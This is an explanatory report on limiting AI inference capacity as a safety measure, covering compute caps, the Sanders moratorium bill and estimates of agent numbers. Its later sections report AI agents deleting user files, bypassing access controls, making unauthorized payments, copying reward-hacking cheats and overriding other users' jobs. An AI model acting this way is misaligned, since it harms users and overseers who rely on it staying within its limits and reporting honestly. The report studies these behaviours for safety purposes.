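# Limits on AI inference capacity as a safety measure

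## What is inference capacity, and what would it mean to limit it?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chat response, a block of code, or the next step of a longer task. Training comes first and builds the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Both require large numbers of specialised chips, which companies keep in data centers. Inference capacity is the amount of model output that the available chips can produce in a given time.

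Many proposals to restrain AI would limit training but not inference. Others would limit the total supply of computing power, for instance by stopping the construction of data centers, which would also limit inference. People disagree about whether limiting inference would make anyone safer, or would mainly make AI scarce and expensive while the most capable models keep improving.

### Training, experiments and inference

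A company that develops AI models uses its chips in three main ways. It trains the models it means to release. It runs experiments, which include small trial training runs, tests of new methods and the generation of artificial training data. And it runs finished models, for customers and for its own staff. Research compute is the part used for experiments, training runs and the company's own research agents, rather than for customers. At the three companies studied in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), most research compute spending went to work other than the final training runs, so a rule that limits only those runs would leave most of that spending unrestricted.

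Current AI chips can train or run any model, as the AI researcher David Krueger points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), but the two jobs make different demands on a chip. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to keep reloading the model's weights from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model runs. Training depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A developer can still move most chips from one job to the other, and where it cannot, the reason may be a contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and the developers may be unable to reassign those chips to research. The research group Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that counting or leaving out such chips would change its estimates for the two companies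 by around 10 to 25 percent.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, judged by how many 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second. By this measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit measures only arithmetic speed, though, and inference capacity can grow at a different rate. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put one year's growth at 2.6-fold for computing power and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents, which are continuously running model sessions that plan and carry out tasks with tools. A limit on chips, megawatts or buildings therefore limits inference capacity only loosely.

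### Inference inside development

Training and inference overlap, because much of modern training consists of inference. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach models to reason. *NgramRL* (2026) describes one training step in a common version, GRPO. The current model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a second model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights according to how each score compares with the group's average. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the next step begins with the adjusted model.

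Writing the attempts is inference, and it is slow. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports timings for the first 60 steps of a training run on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Generation took 49 percent of the time on ordinary workloads and 58 percent when the model reasoned at length. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a higher figure, 70 percent of computational resources, for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. These numbers come from research set-ups, and the share at a leading company could differ, but longer attempts raise it in any set-up. Some systems also run training and generation on the same chips. In the *CTRL* (2026) design, every chip holds part of each process.

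Research agents also make it harder to separate inference from training. A developer that sets agents to write code, launch experiments and read the results is doing AI-automated research, and each agent runs as an inference session much like a customer's. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies the decisive policy question as whether growing inference serves outside users or feeds a training programme within the company, because its consequences depend on which it does.

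### Four kinds of limit

Proposals differ in what they restrict and in what they leave free.

- A training cap limits the computing power that may go into training a model. Inference on existing models stays free, and so do experiments small enough to fall under the threshold.
- A total compute cap limits the stock or growth of AI computing power, whatever its use. The owners of the chips stay free to choose between customers, experiments and one enormous training run. A government could impose such a cap by licensing chip purchases, by issuing tradable permits or by controlling construction.
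- A construction freeze halts the building of new AI data centers and so caps total compute indirectly. Existing data centers stay free to run anything, and software can go on getting more output from the same machines.
- A limit on inference alone restricts how much models may be run, or for what. Training stays free unless a separate rule covers it.

The training cap has the most detailed designs. Under the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) considers, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips go only there, and use monitoring hardware to check that nobody is running prohibited training. Inference on existing systems would continue because these systems are not considered catastrophically dangerous. If developers created systems that were, the regime would extend to inference, either by detecting forbidden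 work such as weapons development or AI research, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Krueger and his co-authors want to build the distinction between training and inference into the hardware, by halting production of chips that can train models and replacing them with "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models.

Limits on inference are usually proposed alongside other measures. The essay *Keep the Future Human* pairs a hard cap on training computation with a limit on the rate at which any one AI system may perform inference. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a narrower restriction, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The rule would not restrict use by customers.

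### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The best-known construction freeze is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, and LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists the two as the same. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill's provisions apply to buildings and equipment.

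The bill covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define or tie to a minimum size. It also covers any site, whatever its purpose, that has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks that can each handle 20 kilowatts or more.

From the day of enactment, the construction or upgrading of such sites "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means that half-built data centers must stop along with planned ones, and the bill has no exemption for projects already under way. Finished data centers may keep running, but their owners may not upgrade them. Because the definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, replacing old racks with newer ones would probably count as an upgrade. The bill doesn't restrict how existing sites are used, so a developer could take chips away from its customers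 and put them all into a training run the day after the law took effect.

The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, policies against job displacement, and sharing of the industry's wealth. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and would need union labor and local consent.

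The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, and of products containing them, to any country without comparable laws if they are for AI data centers or other large-scale training and deployment. This would stop companies from avoiding the law by shipping American hardware to data centers in those countries, but it would not affect chips that foreign data centers already have. The bill also requires quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering eleven items that range from water use to noise. The required items don't include the number of chips or a breakdown between training and inference, so the reports would be a poor guide to how the bill affects either one.

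Neither chamber has passed the bill. By July it had gained relatively little traction in Congress, although at least 100 localities had approved their own moratoriums, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and on November 17 a group of sitting and incoming House Democrats urged passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The House version is in the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remained firmly opposed in mid-November (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat and potential next chair, had threatened a national moratorium in July if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The bill will lapse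 if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

### The added-benefit test

A cap on total compute and a cap on training compute can both slow the growth of training runs. The added benefit of limiting inference is therefore whatever safety a total compute cap provides beyond what a training cap would provide alone.

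An invented example makes this concrete. A developer has 1 million H100-equivalents, and a training cap limits any single run to what 100,000 of them can do in three months. The other 900,000 serve customers, experiments and research agents. The developer then triples its fleet. The largest training run stays where it was, but the remainder grows from 900,000 to 2.9 million. Had a total compute cap held the fleet at 1 million, with the same limit on training runs, the remainder would still be 900,000. The added benefit is the difference that those 2 million extra units make to safety, for better or worse. (The limit on training has to be the same on both sides for the comparison to be fair. A total cap by itself would let the developer pour the whole million into one run.)

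### The case for a total compute cap

Supporters can argue that a training cap alone would let the number of AI chips keep growing. More chips mean more agents at work in the economy and on the internet, and a fault that is tolerable in a thousand agents may not be tolerable in a hundred million. More chips also mean more experiments and more research agents. This matters for training caps because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes, better training data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities under a ceiling on computing power. Meanwhile, businesses and governments would build their operations around cheap AI, and a shutdown would become harder to order each year.

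Another argument for capping the stock of chips concerns cheating, and it applies even if inference itself is not a worry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start, which leaves the other side less time to respond. A cap would slow this loss of response time.

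The argument needs these premises:

- Fewer chips must mean substantially fewer agents. If software lets a fixed stock run several times more of them each year, a cap buys a delay and little else.
- Danger must rise with the number of agents, and not only with the ability of each one.
- AI-automated research must slow down when computing power is scarce, even if developers give research first call on their chips.
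- Dependence on AI must grow with its supply, and a less dependent society must find it easier to impose restrictions later.
- The missing chips must not turn up in other countries or at undeclared sites.

### The case against

Sceptics think the danger comes from frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and their successors. They expect a developer short of chips to limit its customers' use before its researchers'. It could also outbid other users of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Sceptics expect a cap to affect mainly the hospitals, programmers and students who use existing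 models, and frontier models to keep improving. One can hold this view and still want AI development to stop. Krueger calls for an indefinite international moratorium on it, and he considers a halt to new data centers insufficient because it doesn't restrict the chips themselves.

This position has premises of its own:

- The gravest risks must come from new and more capable models, with extra copies of existing ones adding little.
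- Developers must be able to move chips from customers to research, and must be willing to lose the revenue.
- Models must be able to keep improving on a roughly fixed stock of chips.
- Wide use of existing models must be worth enough that losing some of it is a serious cost.
- A training cap must be enforceable while inference carries on around it. Krueger and his co-authors estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. They would need coverage close to that if they also had to keep permitted inference from doing forbidden research: *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inference takes relatively few chips, so screening its content gives high confidence only when virtually every relevant cluster is under watch.

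## How many AI agents can run on a given amount of computing power?

The number of AI agents that can run at once is a simple product:

> agents running at once = chips × concurrent agents per chip

A cap on computing power limits the chips but not the agents per chip, which depend on the model, the task and the software.

### What sets the number of agents per chip

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how much output a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce when running Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked at the time as the most capable open model. Kimi K2.6 has about 1 trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack has to read all of them for every token, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds at its memory speed of 576 terabytes per second. A rack that served a single agent would spend nearly all its time reading weights, leaving its arithmetic units almost idle.

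Batching fixes this because the rack reads the weights once to write the next token for hundreds of agents together. Each extra agent adds some work, since the rack must also read that agent's context (the text the agent is working from) and do the arithmetic for its next token. Total output rises with the size of the batch until the arithmetic units are fully busy, which happens at about 870 agents per rack, or 12 per chip, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. More agents can share the rack after that, but they divide the same total output, so with twice as many agents, each runs about half as fast.

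Longer contexts sharply reduce the number of agents that can run, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. With 25,000 tokens of input, 130 agents are enough to keep a rack's arithmetic units fully busy. Agents tend to have long contexts, which include instructions, files and the results of earlier steps.

Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 real test runs and then estimated the combined output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Dividing their combined output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, gives a rough estimate of how many agents they can run.

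| Input per request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Agents writing 35 tokens per second | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The number of agents varies 40-fold across the rows, even though the chips and the model are the same. The bottom row is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI's calculation processes the whole input afresh for each request. Most of an agent's context stays the same from one step to the next, so a well-designed system stores the processed version and reuses it. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of agent workloads in which more than 95 percent of the context can come from storage. It also reports that long-context agent work now dominates production inference traffic,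 so the estimates in the lower rows are the ones to improve.

Larger models need more memory and usually more arithmetic for each token, so fewer agents fit on a chip. Kimi K2.6 was already well behind the frontier in May, when, according to Epoch AI, it performed about as well as the nine-month-old GPT-5. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, and guesses from the prices that GPT-5.5 is considerably larger. If so, the same chips would run fewer copies of GPT-5.5.

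Software can also increase the number of agents that the same chips can run. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model's weights are read less often. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2, and thinks most major providers already do it.

### How many agents the coming chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, applied the formula to the chips that manufacturers will build through 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, limits how many chips the industry can make. Li and Bye therefore used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be built, then multiplied that number by the number of agents one such chip can run. Epoch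 AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent can do the hours of about 4.2 employees. The frontier agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

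These figures are upper limits. They assume that every chip runs agents around the clock and none is used for training or experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers, enough to run 7 to 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centers could also keep some chips in storage.

Converting agents into workers adds further uncertainty, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. In an earlier calculation by Epoch AI, the result depended heavily on the conversion method. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million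 tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, its output would equal that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could run 6.8 million agents, far fewer than Li and Bye estimate, but argues that their output of code and documents could equal that of 68 to 680 million people. It finds no such advantage for work in ordinary desktop software, where agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task. A count of agents is easier to interpret than a count of equivalent human workers, and closer to what a cap on chips would restrict.

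### Whether a cap would reduce the number

A cap reduces the number of agents only if people want to run more of them than the chips can run. Epoch AI's estimates for the first half of 2026 leave it unclear whether demand exceeded supply. Epoch puts supply at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second and demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion.

The demand estimates are based on software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. About 14 million of them use it every day. If each used around 1 million output tokens a day, like the average Meta employee, together they would need about 200 million tokens per second. If each instead spent the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers on Kimi K2.6, they would need about 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could supply five times the higher figure with short contexts, but only an eighth of it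 with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

The growth rates point more clearly to a shortage. Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while its rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold. If both rates held, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year. A cap that stopped the chip stock from growing would make the shortage come sooner.

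Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to raise the price of large models' output and lead everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper models, leaving the largest ones for work that justifies the price, such as coding. A chip can run more agents if they use smaller models. A cap could therefore substantially reduce the number of large-model agents while the total fell much less, or even rose.

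### How efficiency erodes a cap

How quickly agent numbers grow under a cap depends partly on what the cap counts. A limit on the number of chips is weak if owners may replace old chips with new ones. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. Counting H100-equivalents fixes most of this problem, but an owner could still run more agents by swapping old chips for new ones with the same arithmetic speed, because newer chips also have better memory and better connections between chips. The yearly growth rates mentioned earlier from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for computing power, imply that each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents after a year. The capacity figure is based on an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*,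 which includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

A freeze that also forbids upgrades, as the Sanders bill would, stops these hardware gains at the sites it covers but still allows software gains, which can be large. Nutanix, which sells data center software, cites an analyst's comparison of results on MLPerf, an industry speed test. In it, Nvidia's GB300 systems produced 2.77 times as much output per chip on a reasoning test as they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of better software. At that pace, output per chip would grow nearly eightfold in a year. However, these were new machines, and the easiest improvements usually come early, so the pace may well slow.

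Better models add to this, because a small new model can often do what only a large one could do before. The price of a fixed level of performance reflects both effects. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

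Thirteenfold is best treated as an upper bound on how fast agents could multiply on frozen chips:

- Prices include profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance and lose it as competitors catch up. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. A vanishing premium doesn't free any chips.
- Some of the fall comes from better hardware, which a strict freeze would stop. The GB300 does about 37 times as much per dollar as the P100, or roughly 1.5-fold more for each year between them.
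- Benchmarks consist of short, well-defined problems. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on exam questions may still do worse over a day of unsupervised work.

gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports a lower estimate from Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, that inference costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Suppose a government freezes a stock of chips that can run 10 million agents at the level of today's frontier models, and forbids upgrades. The table shows how many agents of the same ability those chips could run later. The ninefold rate is the 13-fold fall in price divided by the 1.5-fold hardware gain. The threefold rate is the slower 4.7-fold fall divided by the same gain.

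| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (software, cautious) | 10 million | 30 million | 90 million |
| 9-fold (software, fast) | 10 million | 90 million | 810 million |
| 13-fold (upper bound) | 10 million | 130 million | 1.7 billion |

The true figure probably lies between the first two rows, since part of the early fall in prices reflects lower profits. Even in the cautious row, the number of agents grows ninefold in two years on the same chips.

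The freeze would still slow growth in the number of agents, because the same efficiency gains would also multiply agents without it. Suppose the chips' capacity to run agents would otherwise keep growing 4.6-fold a year. With the threefold software gain, 10 million agents would become 138 million after one year without the freeze, but only 30 million with it. Under the freeze, the number would take about 17 months longer to reach 138 million. With the ninefold gain, one year of lost hardware growth would cause a delay of about eight months. Each further year would add the same delay, so a long freeze would hold back growth in the number of agents by several years.

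The 4.6-fold rate may not last, although in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* still showed the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5-fold a year. Software gains might also slow if a freeze left researchers short of chips for experiments. A freeze therefore means fewer agents at any given date and a longer wait before any given number is reached, but it doesn't stop the number from growing.

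### Why frontier agents need not multiply

The table covers agents of a fixed ability, but frontier models become more capable over time. Each new one may need more computation per agent than the last, because it is larger or works through more steps before it answers. With a frozen stock of computing power, the number of frontier agents grows only if efficiency improves faster than the computation needed per agent increases.

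With the threefold software gain in the example, the frozen stock could run 30 million agents of the older ability after a year, up from 10 million. If next year's frontier model needs three times as much computation per agent before that gain, the stock could instead run 10 million frontier agents, the same number as at the start. If the new model needs ten times as much, the number falls to 3 million. The owners could also divide the stock between older and frontier agents. A freeze might therefore hold the number of frontier agents steady for years while the possible number of agents at the older level tripled annually. Whether this makes the freeze useful for safety depends on how capable agents must be before large numbers of them are dangerous.

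The newest abilities will probably often be expensive to use. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about reasoning models, describes how the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls quickly, while the best results on hard tasks come from spending more, because models answer more accurately when they reason for longer.

When a company finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that there would be millions of copies. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord argued that if a new model reached its abilities through 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips could handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once, so the model's immediate effect on the world would be smaller. The first systems to match human experts might even cost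 more to run than the experts' wages, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them before they spread.

Ord adds that one could equally describe the change as a loss of speed, since the company could keep the same number of copies and let each take 100 times as long. The amount of work done in a day would be the same either way. Amodei estimated that AI systems worked 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so a 100-fold slowdown would bring them to human speed or below.

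A modest number of agents can also do a large amount of work if they run fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes one company running about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing power. Those copies do as many hours of thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. A rule that counted running sessions would count 50 times as many in the slower fleet, although a cap on chips would treat the two fleets much the same.

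A company can also trade in the other direction, running fewer agents with more computation each, and a cap gives less protection against this. A company with chips for 10 million agents could run 100,000 agents with 100 times the computation each. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times more inference improves performance about as much as 25 times more training. Even with a frozen stock of chips, a company could therefore get more capable agents by running only a few and turning away other users. When Ord wrote, in 2025, many methods for using extra inference stopped helping beyond some point, and going further took new research. That research was moving quickly, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

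## Would fewer AI agents mean less danger?

Capping the number of AI agents could reduce danger in four ways, and numbers matter differently in each:

- **Accidents.** Every agent is another chance for something to go wrong, so ordinary accidents should rise in proportion to the number of agents.
- **Crime.** Agents are cheap labor for fraud and hacking. Harm should rise with the amount of labor criminals can get, though more slowly once they have used up the best targets.
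- **Spread.** Agents may copy each other's bad behavior. Among agents in contact with one another, harm could rise faster than their number.
- **Takeover.** A large enough population of agents might overpower human institutions. Numbers would matter little below some threshold and a great deal above it.

### Accidents

If accidents happen independently, halving the number of agents should halve the number of accidents. Everyday mistakes fit this pattern fairly well. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted some users' files and entire databases without their consent. Each deletion harmed one user or business, so with half as many sessions, about half as many people would probably have lost data.

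Copies of one model share its faults, so many can have accidents at once. A misleading instruction that causes one copy to make a mistake may do the same to thousands on the same day. The average number of accidents would still rise in proportion to the number of agents, but the worst days would have many more accidents than if the agents failed independently.

The arithmetic changes for a disaster so severe that one is enough. If each of N agents has a probability p of causing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

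> 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that any one agent causes the disaster within the year, is one in a million. Then 100,000 agents have about a 10 percent chance of causing it, 1 million have a 63 percent chance, and 10 million are almost certain to cause it. Cutting the population from 100 million to 10 million would therefore make almost no difference. If p is one in a billion, the same cut lowers the chance from about 10 percent to 1 percent. A cap therefore helps most against disasters so rare that even the uncapped population would probably not cause one.

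We can't tell from published incidents how accidents vary with the number of agents. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered many months later. In one, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made an unauthorized payment from it. To calculate a rate from such a list, we would need to know how many agents were running at the time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is similarly limited. Of the 24 incidents it takes from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the total depends heavily on how much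 companies choose to publish.

The cases are more informative about what makes an individual agent dangerous. OpenAI describes a model that can work toward a goal for a long time and that often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its test environment, where earlier models would stop. Replacing the earlier models with this one raises p even if N stays the same. Training can also raise p. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders missed.

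Better containment lowers p. Anthropic reported its own incidents, dating back to April, in which three Claude models were involved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented them.

### Crime

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to the AI Incident Database. Anthropic reported that the attackers used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. With little human supervision, Claude looked for security flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Without AI, the attackers would have needed many more people to do the same work.

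So far, AI seems to help criminals mainly as extra labor. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the international law firm Clyde & Co, suggests that AI's most immediate effect may often be to increase the scale, speed and quality of existing attacks. Criminals also don't seem to need the best models. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. With one exception, the operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Stricter safeguards on the top models may partly explain this.

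A training cap would not affect these operations, because they run on existing models. A total compute cap could make them more expensive, and this is one of the better arguments for limiting inference. The effect would depend on the crime. Suppose a scam attempt uses 10 cents' worth of inference and brings in 50 cents on average. If the price of inference rises tenfold, each attempt costs a dollar and loses money. Now suppose breaking into a company takes $1,000 of inference and brings in $500,000 on average. The same price rise adds $9,000 to the cost, which would deter almost no one.

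Scarce inference capacity would raise prices, which would discourage mass, low-margin crime but do little to prevent attacks on valuable targets. Even the effect on mass crime might fade, because scammers can switch to smaller models and efficiency gains would push prices back down.

### Spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade rigging code to pass that test. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

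Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their members' code. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats gave only partial protection. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

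Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12 percent.

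Behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to later problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a smaller experiment, where agents solved two problems in one conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others.

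Copying can make harm grow faster than the number of agents, because a larger connected group is more likely to include an agent that cheats unprompted and also has more members to copy it. Suppose one agent in 10,000 cheats unprompted, and half of the agents that share a record with it follow. A team of 100 has a 1 percent chance of a first cheat, which would lead to about 50 more, so the expected number of copied cheats is about 0.5. A team of 1,000 has nearly a 10 percent chance of a first cheat, which would lead to about 500 more, so the expected number is about 48, almost a hundred times as many from ten times as many agents.

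If the company instead ran ten separate teams of 100, the expected number would be only 5. The company could get most of the safety benefit by keeping teams apart, without running fewer agents. A cap on computing power wouldn't have this effect by itself, because the remaining agents could all still communicate with one another.

### Large groups and small ones

Several studies compare a group of agents with a single agent, which shows that being in a group matters but not that larger groups are worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't fully achieve both. In some runs one agent did the whole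 job, and in others a project manager agent split it among eight coder agents, all running on the same model.

The teams' software was less safe than the single agent's, sometimes by a wide margin. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower, while with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

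Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the average difference between single agents and teams. Putting one agent in charge of safety, and giving the whole team a written safety specification, brought the teams' results to the level of a single agent. The standard team always had nine members, so the experiment can't show whether a team of 90 would do worse.

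*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that served everybody. Each agent in a team served a different user, but the team shared a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a group's food order. In one setting, the users were researchers whose agents shared a budget of model output that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed jobs worth 30 percent of the best possible total, while a single Opus 5 agent reached 64 percent.

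Paliskara and colleagues also varied the size of the teams in this setting. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. The larger teams had different tasks, so size may not be the only cause. The result was mostly wasted capacity rather than danger, although GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. A cap would make similar competition for scarce model output more common. The experiment didn't test a plentiful budget for comparison, so it's unclear whether scarcity provokes this behavior.

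Other tests examined group size more directly. Vaid compared teams of 7 with teams of 256 before any cheat had appeared in the record, and found almost no cheating in either (0 of 155 agents in the small teams and 2 of 159 in the large ones). *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. This tendency stayed about the same or grew slightly stronger in larger groups.

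*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of group sizes by simulating a naming game. Two agents meet at random, each picks one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. After many rounds, the population usually settles on one word. In small groups, early luck can decide which word wins. As groups grow, the same word wins more often, until the outcome is certain. With one model and one pair of words, the same word won 63 percent of the time in the smallest group shown and 100 percent in the largest.

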